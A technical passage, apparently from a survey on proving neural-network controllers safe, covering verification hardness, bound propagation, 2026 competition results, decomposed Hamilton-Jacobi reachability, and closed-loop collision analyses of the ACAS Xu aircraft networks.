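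Froese and colleagues prove that verification is hard even for a network with one input if the number of layers is unbounded, because a deep network can extract many numbers from a single one. For instance, the input 415926 could stand for the three choices 41, 59 and 26. The early layers extract these numbers one after another, and the later layers check whether the choices solve a puzzle. A network with one input and many layers can therefore encode the same problem as a shallower network with many inputs.

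The region count shows the same effect. For a network with one input, *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives the maximum number of regions as the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers. This maximum is 2,601 for two hidden layers of 50 neurons, but about 10³⁴ for twenty such layers.

This construction needs a very precise input. Ten two-digit choices take up twenty digits, but a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only about sixteen, and a distance sensor accurate to a centimetre gives far fewer. So although the theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every deep network with one input, a typical braking controller could still be easy to verify.

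### Would a little noise make hard networks easy?

The hard networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so slightly changing the weights might make the networks easy to verify. A similar change helps the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It is very slow on some specially designed problems, but adding a little random noise to any problem makes it fast on average.

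In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers an adversary who designs a network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every network the adversary might choose.

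The proof translates logic puzzles with m conditions into networks with one hidden layer. In each puzzle, either all the conditions can hold at once or at least a tenth always fail, so the difference between the two cases in the network's largest output grows in proportion to m. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but is smaller. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 conditions.

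Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Training is not designed to produce hard networks, and it may produce ones with much simpler structure. The hard networks also have an input for each variable in the puzzle, so the result leaves open whether noise helps when there are only a few inputs. Froese and colleagues note that it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

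### How practical verifiers avoid counting regions

Practical verifiers use *bound propagation*, which takes a box of inputs and computes limits on what each layer can output. A single pass can cover an enormous number of regions, so verifiers rarely need to examine every one.

For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

We want to prove that y, whose true maximum is 0.5, never exceeds 0.7. The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 0.5. This only shows that y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's value at x = 1 with the second neuron's value at x = 0.5 or less, although both neurons receive the same x.

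One remedy is *input splitting*. If we divide the range of x into ten equal pieces and repeat the calculation on each, the largest bound is 0.6, which proves the property.

Another remedy is to use straight lines instead of fixed numbers as bounds. Since max(0, z) is never less than z, the second neuron's output is at least x − 0.5. The first neuron's output equals x on this range, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves the property in one pass, without splitting. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues used for control problems, does this for whole networks on a graphics card. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as it can.

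Input splitting works best with few inputs. Verifiers limit the number of boxes by splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive, but for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, even halving every range once would produce a number of boxes with 925 digits. Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split on neurons instead. They treat positive and negative values of a neuron's weighted sum as separate cases, so that the neuron is linear in each. Every split still doubles the number of cases, but if the input box is small, most neurons' weighted sums may keep the same sign throughout it, and those neurons need no splitting.

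The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, show how much time these methods can save. They have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula allows about 10⁵¹ regions. Early verifiers took seconds to days per problem and didn't finish some. In 2026 the verifier PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems in a competition's benchmark.

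### Results from the 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on benchmarks from many fields. Most of the problems concern a network on its own, not a closed loop over time. The table compares control problems with image problems:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
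|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| Image networks trained to be robust | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63% |

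Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every control problem in the table. So did Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The quadrotor problems were hard for the other tools, none of which solved more than about 11% of them.

The image percentages would probably be higher for an ordinary selection of problems. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude problems that a simple bounding pass could prove, and the benchmark of robust networks includes problems chosen because alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds.

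But a solved image problem usually establishes much less than a solved cersyve problem. It typically shows that small changes to the pixels of one picture don't change the network's answer, whereas the safety certificates in cersyve must hold for every state in a bounded state space. The cersyve problems include the system's dynamics in the network, so a proof can show that a set of states is invariant, and hence that the system stays safe indefinitely.

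The number of inputs matters less if most of them can't change. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image network with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters, but in some of them only one pixel could vary. Large networks can also be easy to verify when they have few inputs and a simple structure. Five tools solved every problem in a benchmark of two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters, each built from at most 64 linear functions. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems for small text classifiers with 30 inputs, so there is no sharp limit at five or six inputs.

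High scores are not fully reliable, because verifiers can contain bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, while the next best tool reported proofs for 61.5%. The designers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so this benchmark is poor at exposing a tool that wrongly answers "safe". Across the main benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. When the right answer is unknown, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently.

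## When can a large system be analysed in small pieces?

A proof about the closed loop has to cover the machine's state as well as the network, and grids over the state become too large after a handful of variables. One remedy is to cut the system into pieces, analyse each piece on its own small grid and combine the results. Depending on the system and the question, the combined result can match the large grid's exactly, be too cautious, or wrongly include dangerous states among the safe ones.

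### The value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from a function l(x) that is positive if the state x is safe and zero or negative if it is unsafe. For the drone and the wall, l can be the distance to the wall. The *value function* V(x, t) is the largest value of l that commands can achieve t seconds after the system starts at x. If V(x, t) ≤ 0, even the best commands leave the system in the unsafe set at that moment, so x belongs to the backward reachable set.

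For example, a drone flying at the wall at 8 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs at least two seconds and 8 metres to stop. If it starts 9 metres away, V is 1. If it starts 7 metres away, V is −1, and the drone will hit the wall.

At t = 0, V equals l. A program stores these values at the points of a grid and then extends t in small steps, using the equation

∂V/∂t = max over u of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u).

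Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V lists the slope of V along each variable. The right side is the fastest rate at which any command can improve the outcome. With wind, the calculation also uses the gust that worsens the outcome most. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, put the practical limit of such grids at about five state variables.

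### Cutting a car in two

The Dubins car is a simple model of a car that drives at constant speed v and can only steer. Its state is its position (x, y) and heading θ, and its command is the turn rate ω:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

Neither x nor y appears in the other's equation, so the pairs (x, θ) and (y, θ) are each self-contained, although they share the heading θ and the steering command. With 100 points per axis, the full grid has a million cells, while the two smaller grids have 20,000 in total.

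Suppose the car must avoid a square obstacle with |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 0.5. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) describe the obstacle as the overlap of two strips, one for each condition. They compute a backward reachable set for the first strip on the (x, θ) grid and another for the second on the (y, θ) grid. They then use *back-projection* to turn each result into a set of full states by allowing the missing variable to take any value. The overlap of these two sets is the backward reachable set of the whole car.

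A program can check whether a state is in this three-dimensional set without storing the set. It looks up the value of each pair and takes the larger value. The state is in the set only if that value is zero or negative.

The result is exact because the car only has to leave one strip to miss the obstacle. If it can steer out of the x strip, its y position doesn't matter. On a grid with 251 points per axis, the full calculation took Chen and colleagues about 80 minutes and the split one took about 30 seconds. Plots of the two results were indistinguishable.

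### Which questions can be split

Whether the pieces can be combined exactly depends on the question. Let A be a condition on the first piece and B a condition on the second. If both pieces depend on the same command, as they do in the Dubins car, there are four cases:

| Question | Do the separate answers give the full answer? |
|---|---|
| Can some control reach A or B? | yes |
| Does every control end in A and B? | yes |
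| Can some control reach A and B? | not always |
| Does every control end in A or B? | not always |

The square obstacle is an example of the second question. Every control ends in both A and B exactly when every control ends in A and every control ends in B. The third question is different, because the control that reaches A may not be the one that reaches B. To enter a parking space, a car might have to turn left to reach the right x and turn right to reach the right y. The separate answers would both be "yes", even though the car can't turn both ways at once.

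This conflict can't occur if each piece has its own controls, and Chen and colleagues prove that all four questions then split exactly into questions about the individual pieces. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) shows algebraically that if each block of variables has its own dynamics, controls and disturbances, the term containing the best command and the worst disturbance is a sum with one part per block, so a program can optimise each part separately.

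### Leaking corners

The fourth question matters whenever there are two things to avoid. Suppose a Dubins car with a turning radius of 4 metres drives north-east into the corner of a room, and is 3 metres from both the east wall and the north wall. If it turns left as sharply as it can, it gets only 1.2 metres closer to the east wall, so the (x, θ) piece counts as safe. A sharp right turn does the same for the north wall, so the (y, θ) piece counts as safe too. But the left turn needs 6.8 metres to the north and the right turn needs 6.8 metres to the east, so the car will crash however it steers, even though the combined analysis classifies its state as safe.

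Researchers call such errors *leaking corners* because they appear where the boundaries of the pieces' sets meet. They make a verifier unsound, which is worse than making it too cautious. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) traces them to inconsistent controls and corrects the value function with local updates around the corners. The paper demonstrates the method on a system with two state variables, much smaller than the systems that need splitting.

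A program can also check for conflicts between the pieces by recording every command that keeps each piece safe, not just the best one. When the car is 3 metres from both walls, both pieces permit driving straight ahead. At 1.2 metres, one piece permits only the sharpest left turn and the other only the sharpest right turn. The conflict appears only after the car is trapped, so the program has to check every state the car might reach. *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (2024) uses this idea for the related problem of stabilising a system. It shows that the combined result is exact if the pieces share a permitted command at every state and time under consideration.

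### From one moment to an interval

The four questions above concern where a system is at one moment, but a safety property covers every moment up to the horizon. A car might cross the strip |x| ≤ 0.5 during the first second and the strip |y| ≤ 0.5 during the third, and so never touch the square obstacle. If we find the states that must enter each strip at some time and take the overlap, the result is sound but can be much too cautious, because it may include this car among those that cannot avoid the obstacle.

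Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, avoid this by taking the larger of the pieces' values at each moment, and then the smallest of these results over time. They tested the method on a chase between two drones, splitting four variables into two pairs. At about 24 million points on the exact boundary of the unsafe region, the computed boundary was off by no more than about one grid spacing.

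But this method can miss dangerous states because it checks only one moment at a time. Suppose a trolley on a rail must travel at between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and a danger zone one metre long begins 0.6 metres ahead. The trolley will enter the zone within 1.2 seconds at any speed. The method misses this danger because the trolley isn't certain to be in the zone at any particular moment: at its fastest it leaves after 1.07 seconds, before it would arrive at its slowest.

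Chen and colleagues state that combining the moments is exact as long as the backward reachable set is not empty at any of them. The trolley example shows that this condition is not enough. If we add a second danger zone from 100 to 200 metres along the rail, none of the sets is empty over a two-second horizon, but the method still misses the trolley's original position. Their proof establishes only that every state the method marks as dangerous is dangerous. A safety proof needs the reverse, that every dangerous state is marked, so without a further argument it is better to use the overly cautious overlap.

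When a task involves several targets over time, such as visiting two places in either order while avoiding a third, researchers can split the task instead of the state. Many results for a controller acting alone don't carry over directly when an opponent or a disturbance acts against it. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, prove that one important result does carry over under a monotonicity assumption, and give a counterexample for when the assumption fails.

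### Disturbances and larger vehicles

Disturbances that affect both pieces make the combined answer more conservative. The calculation for each piece uses the worst disturbance for that piece, even if no single disturbance is worst for both. Chen and colleagues added errors to the Dubins car's motion in x, y and turn rate. The turn-rate error affects both pieces, and the split calculation gave a larger danger region than the full one. Without that error, the two regions matched.

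They also applied the method to two quadrotor models. The first moves in a vertical plane and has six variables: horizontal position and speed, vertical position and speed, tilt, and rate of rotation. It splits into two four-variable pieces that both include tilt and rate of rotation. The drone has to avoid a square, so the separate answers combine exactly at each moment. With 100 points per axis, the two smaller grids take up 800 megabytes in total, compared with 4 terabytes for the full grid.

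The second model has ten variables and describes a drone near hover, with wind along each axis. It splits into three pieces, two with four variables and one with two, which share no variables, controls or disturbances. The number of cells falls from 10²⁰ to about 200 million. Chen and colleagues computed the states from which the drone can reach a target region over a horizon of one second. They report no computation times for either quadrotor, but no piece has more than four variables, within the practical limit of about five.

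The ten-variable model splits into independent pieces because it assumes the drone stays near hover. Each tilt angle then affects motion in only one horizontal direction, and thrust affects only height. When a real drone tilts steeply, more thrust also pushes it sideways, so the pieces are no longer independent. A proof based on this model therefore has to bound either the tilt or the error it causes.

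Systems that split exactly are also useful for checking other methods. *Contract2Reach* (2026) describes a test problem with 40 variables, in which one "publisher" influences 39 "subscribers". Given the publisher's trajectory, each subscriber follows its own one-variable linear equation. The correct value at any state is therefore easy to compute, although a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10⁸⁰ cells. Researchers can check a neural network trained on all 40 variables against these values.

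### Linear systems with thousands of variables

In a linear system, the next state is a matrix times the current state, plus an input. Such systems can be verified at much larger sizes, even if every variable affects every other. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that transform the variables to weaken the links between pieces, compute a set for each piece, and take the overlap, which gives an overapproximation.

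Computers can multiply matrices with thousands of rows, but sets with thousands of dimensions are much harder to handle. The method in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) therefore keeps the full matrix and splits only the sets. It groups the variables into pairs and represents the possible values of each pair as a polygon.

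Let Φ be the matrix for one time step, so that Φᵏ covers k steps. If X_j(0) contains the starting values of pair j, then, leaving inputs aside, the possible values of pair i after k steps lie in

X_i(k) = Φᵏ_i1 X_1(0) + Φᵏ_i2 X_2(0) + ... + Φᵏ_ib X_b(0),

where b is the number of pairs and Φᵏ_ij is the two-by-two block of Φᵏ that describes the effect of pair j on pair i. Adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other.

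If the property mentions only pair i, the program computes only X_i. This differs from deleting variables outside the cone of influence, because the other pairs still affect X_i through the matrix. The program also skips any block that is zero. Each step starts again from X(0), so the overapproximation of one step doesn't carry into the next. This avoids the wrapping effect if the set of possible inputs stays the same over time.

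Bogomolov and colleagues compared their method with SpaceEx, an established tool for linear systems, on engineering models. The table shows the time each needed to bound one variable over 20,000 time steps, and how much wider the new method's bounds were at the end:

| Model | Variables | New method | SpaceEx | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 8 | 1.1 s | 1.9 s | 22% |
| PDE | 84 | 4.4 s | 62 s | 82% |
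| Heat | 200 | 25 s | 102 s | 0.05% |
| ISS | 270 | 2.5 s | 79 s | 15% |
| Beam | 384 | 54 s | 332 s | −30% |
| FOM | 1,006 | 11 s | failed | – |
| MNA5 | 10,913 | 23 min | failed | – |

The new method was faster and more precise for the beam. For the largest model, bounding one variable took 23 minutes, but an attempt to bound all of them timed out after more than a day.

The method loses precision because it treats the pairs as independent. Suppose two variables in different pairs both range from −1 to 1 but always add up to zero. The program uses only their separate ranges, so it computes a range of −2 to 2 for their sum. Properties that involve many variables therefore tend to be harder to prove.

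A second comparison, with a tool called Hylaa, confirms this. Both tools checked the systems only at fixed time steps. The property for the largest model involves two variables, and the new method proved it in about 7 minutes, while Hylaa took nearly 10 hours. But the PDE and FOM properties involve all the variables, and Hylaa was faster on both. Hylaa also proved all nine properties in the comparison. The new method failed on FOM and on ISS, whose property involves half the variables, and could prove these two only with longer time steps.

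### What a neural controller does to the pieces

None of these examples includes a neural network. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculations show only whether the drone or car *can* stay safe. To analyse a particular network, we have to replace the freely chosen command with the network's output.

For the Dubins car, the turn rate becomes ω = π(x, y, θ). The heading now depends on x and y, so neither (x, θ) nor (y, θ) is self-contained. Two cars with the same x and heading but different y may steer differently, and after a moment their x positions differ too. A network that receives every variable can thus join pieces that were separate in the physics. (With a fixed network, there is no longer any conflict over which command to use, but this doesn't help if neither piece can be analysed alone.)

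The linear method has a similar problem. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions but not across them, so the closed loop has a single matrix Φ only while the controller's input stays in one region. If the set of possible states covers many regions, the verifier has to handle many matrices.

A verifier can keep the pieces separate by computing, for each x and θ, the range of turn rates that the network might output for any y in the room. The (x, θ) calculation then treats the turn rate as a disturbance within this range. This is sound because the range includes the network's actual output. If the network steers almost the same way at every y, the range is narrow and the calculation loses little precision. If the range runs from hard left to hard right, the calculation marks as unsafe every state from which some steering could cause a collision, even if the network would never steer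 that way.

### Treating missing variables as disturbances

Researchers use the same approach for physical systems that don't split exactly. Mitchell and Tomlin, in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* (2003), project a system onto fewer variables and treat the missing ones as disturbances. They illustrate the method by analysing three-variable systems with two-variable grids.

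The result can be very cautious. If we also drop the heading from the Dubins car, leaving only x, we have to assume that the heading can change instantly in the worst possible way. At 5 metres per second, every x within 10 metres of the obstacle would then count as dangerous over a two-second horizon, even for a car driving away.

Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, reduce this caution by limiting the values that the missing variables can take. They draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that its rate of change depends on, then cut the graph into small overlapping pieces. In one example, each of four variables drives the one before it:

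dz₁/dt = z₂ + d, dz₂/dt = z₃, dz₃/dt = z₄, dz₄/dt = u,

where d is a disturbance and u the command. The pieces are (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₃, z₄). The first piece needs z₃, which it doesn't contain. But the second piece shows which values of z₃ could still lead to danger for a given z₂. Any other value is already known to be safe, so the first calculation has to consider only the dangerous ones. All three calculations run backwards in time together and update these limits at each step.

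Li and Chen prove that the result always contains the true danger region. The split calculation took 2.5 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for the full grid, and plots show its region as slightly larger than the true one. They also analysed a six-variable car model over two seconds, using pieces of two or three variables, which took 17 minutes to compute. They had no full solution to compare it with, so the test doesn't show how much the split overestimated the danger region. Engineers who need more precision can use larger pieces, but these take more computation.

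It may be possible to get an exact answer without treating the links between pieces as disturbances. Liuzza, Falcone and colleagues (2021), in *On the distributed backward reachability problem for large scale systems*, call that approach inherently conservative. They prove that any backward reachability problem for a network of connected systems has an equivalent distributed form, in which each system solves a local problem and repeatedly exchanges results with its neighbours. The theorem applies to any type of dynamics, but it doesn't provide a way to solve the local problems, whose size depends on how many neighbours each system has. A controller that receives every variable can make all the systems neighbours, and each local problem may then be as large as the original.

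## How is a controller that reads a few state variables proved safe?

A network that reads every variable can link parts of the system that are physically separate, so verifiers usually analyse the closed loop as a whole. This is practical when there are only a few variables. Some methods work out which states the system can reach from its starting states. Others look for a function whose value shows that the system can never become unsafe.

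### The cell method

The most direct method divides the state space into boxes called *cells*. A program keeps a list of the cells the system might reach, starting with those that contain the initial states. For each cell on the list, a network verifier finds every command the network might give in that cell. The program then computes a region containing every state these commands could lead to in one step, and adds every cell that overlaps this region to the list.

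The program stops when it reaches an unsafe cell or finds no new cells. If it finds no new cells, the cells on the list form an invariant set, so the system stays safe indefinitely.

For example, suppose a drone flies at a wall, and once a second a network tells it to coast or brake. Coasting at speed v takes the drone v metres closer. Braking cuts the speed by 4 metres per second and takes it v − 2 metres closer, or stops it after v²/8 metres if v is below 4. The network coasts at 18 metres or more and brakes at any shorter distance. The cells are 4 metres by 2 metres per second, each includes its lower limits but not its upper ones, and a drone that has stopped has separate cells. The drone starts 16 to 20 metres away at 6 to 8 metres per second. The first two steps are:

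| Step | Cell | Command | Next distance | Next speed | Distance cells entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–20 m, 6–8 m/s | coast | 8–14 m | 6–8 m/s | 8–12, 12–16 |
| 1 | 16–20 m, 6–8 m/s | brake | 10–16 m | 2–4 m/s | 8–12, 12–16 |
| 2 | 8–12 m, 6–8 m/s | brake | 2–8 m | 2–4 m/s | 0–4, 4–8 |
| 2 | 12–16 m, 6–8 m/s | brake | 6–12 m | 2–4 m/s | 4–8, 8–12 |
| 2 | 8–12 m, 2–4 m/s | brake | 6–11.5 m | 0 | 4–8, 8–12 |
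| 2 | 12–16 m, 2–4 m/s | brake | 10–15.5 m | 0 | 8–12, 12–16 |

One of the new cells covers distances of 0 to 4 metres at 2 to 4 metres per second. It includes states where the drone is about to hit the wall, so the proof fails. The real drone is safe, however, because it coasts only from 18 metres or more. It is therefore still at least 10 metres away when it starts braking, and it needs at most 8 metres to stop.

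*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of error in this method, and both occur here. The network coasts in part of the first cell and brakes in the rest, so the program has to allow for a drone that coasts from 16 metres. The program also rounds outwards to whole cells. Braking in the second step leaves the drone at least 2 metres from the wall, but the cell containing that distance starts at zero.

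Halving the cells' length to 2 metres solves the problem but doubles the number of cells. The network now brakes everywhere in the 16–18 cell and coasts everywhere in the 18–20 cell. Coasting drones are 10 to 14 metres from the wall after one second and 4 to 10 metres from it after two, and they stop at least 2 metres away. If a drone brakes immediately, it stops farther away. After that no new cells appear, and the proof is complete.

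### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tested closed-loop verification most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it gives the aircraft carrying it (the *ownship*) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3.

The advisory depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

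Engineers originally computed the best advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so it needs only the five remaining inputs.

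Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these prototype networks. Their verifier extends the simplex method to ReLU neurons. It lets a neuron's input and output disagree temporarily, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the neuron into two cases only after several repairs. It proved for 42 networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, which took about 11 hours in total. It also proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. For another network, it found an input on which the advisory differed from the table's. (The tool used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues note that this falls short of a guarantee of soundness.)

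Each of these properties concerns a single decision. A strong right turn may come too late, or the network may reverse it a second later. Even a sequence of sensible advisories can lead to a collision if the pilot responds slowly. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the system advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. To rule this out, a proof has to include the motion of both aircraft and the pilot's delay.

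### Proving whole encounters safe

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the cell method to two simpler systems inspired by the same family. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The property to be proved is that the aircraft never have a *near midair collision*, which means coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically at the same time.

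| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 3 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions for the network verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time to answer them | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |

Both systems passed. The list of reachable cells eventually stopped changing and contained no near midair collision, so the guarantee has no time limit. The computation could have taken even longer with equally small cells everywhere, but Julian and Kochenderfer used them only where the aircraft are close or could soon be.

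The proofs hold only under specific assumptions about how the aircraft behave. The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the ownship's acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. When this limit was raised to 6, the program could no longer rule out a collision, although one may not actually be possible. The HorizontalCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second while the ownship flies at 200 and turns exactly as advised. Allowing the turn rates to vary even slightly made the proof fail. With networks retrained to give advisories more readily, the proof held for turn rates that deviated by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but these networks also gave more alerts.

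With a pilot delay of three seconds, VerticalCAS could keep reversing its advisories until the aircraft were too close. A rule blocking a second reversal fixed this. Sensor error was harder to handle. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed HorizontalCAS's position measurements to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, the network verifier took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells permitted strong turns in both directions.

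They also couldn't prove HorizontalCAS safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed. If the intruder is at least as fast and agile as the ownship and may manoeuvre in any way, it can chase the ownship until they collide, so no choice of cells can make the proof succeed.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Under these rules a proof fails if a collision is possible at all, even if it would take an absurdly unlikely series of manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues (led by Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex) therefore calculated an upper bound on the probability of a collision. For each cell c, the bound is

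P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′).

A(c) contains the advisories that the network might give in cell c. Each i is a possible combination of accelerations by the two aircraft, with probability pᵢ, and Cᵢ contains the cells that combination might lead to. Collision cells have P = 1. The program always picks the worst advisory and the worst next cell, so errors can only make the bound too high.

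They first tried this on a version of VerticalCAS with a fixed intruder speed. With 340,000 cells, the bound was 1, which is uninformative. They then split the cells where the possible next cells had very different probabilities, which gave 8.9 million cells and a bound of about 0.03. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million.

In the full version, where the networks have four inputs, they proved that the probability of a near midair collision is less than 0.0605 for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

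A risk of 6% would be unacceptable for a real aircraft, but it applies to the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast. The model's assumptions about the ownship are also pessimistic. After an alert, it responds a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. With both aircraft initially in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. These bounds all depend on the probabilities assumed for each acceleration, and a proof about the network can't establish whether those probabilities are right.

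### Collisions in the original networks

None of this applies directly to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have more inputs and have to handle a wide range of speeds. Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove these networks safe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Two aircraft seen from above have eight position and velocity variables, but advisories depend on the aircraft's positions and headings only relative to each other. Bak and Tran could therefore fix the intruder's position and set its heading to due east, which leaves five variables: the relative position in two directions, the ownship's heading and the two speeds.

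One method adds a step that rounds the state variables before passing them to the network. All states that round to the same values then receive the same advisory, which a program can find by running the network once. This works for networks of any size and with any kind of neuron, as long as there are few enough inputs to list every combination of rounded values.

Bak and Tran's search runs backwards from the collision states, which they divided into 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, the program computes which states one second earlier could have led to it under a given advisory, and keeps only those in which the network would have given that advisory. It repeats this until no states are left or until it reaches an encounter's starting point, where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart.

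The program usually found a collision within a minute. Collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding, even though the model assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the intruder approaches the ownship from behind, and the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path when it was already moving out of it.

In another collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so one of the network's inputs changes by its full range although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Encoding the same variable differently, for example as horizontal coordinates, would have avoided the jump.

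Random testing rarely finds some of these cases. When the aircraft were also converging in altitude, 150 million simulated encounters produced about seven collisions, all with the ownship flying at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. One proof, which took 32 minutes, covers an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour). Another, which took about a minute, fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as in the HorizontalCAS proof. Both proofs apply only to the networks with the rounding step, so an aircraft would have to use that step too. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger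 zone in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets could extend the method to continuous time, but they did not do this for the published result.

Another way to reduce the work is to check only the cells where the next command matters. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues calculated these cells from the physics alone for a simple game in which an intruder tries to hit an aircraft. Of 23.2 million cells, only 185,000 were critical, meaning that the right command would keep the aircraft safe and a wrong one might not. But they could prove their small network safe in only 21,400 of these, and more than 90% of the others contained a real mistake. Fewer than 10% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, so ordinary tests would rarely have revealed the mistakes.

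### Taylor models

Cells discard information about how variables are related. For example, suppose a speed lies between 3 and 5, and at each step the controller subtracts half of the current speed. The true range after one step is 1.5 to 2.5. A program that tracks the speed and the command separately subtracts a command between 1.5 and 2.5 from a speed between 3 and 5, which gives 0.5 to 3.5. The width of the true range halves at every step while the computed width grows by half, so after ten steps the true width is 0.002 and the computed width is 115.

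A *Taylor model* avoids much of this error by writing each quantity as a polynomial in the uncertain starting values, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. If the starting speed is 4 + b, with b between −1 and 1, then the command is 2 + 0.5b. Both formulas contain the same b, so the program can subtract the command from the starting speed and get a new speed of exactly 2 + 0.5b.

Neural networks are not polynomials, so they need some preparation. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, use networks of sigmoid neurons, which output s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of max(0, z). This function satisfies the differential equation

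ds/dz = s(1 − s),

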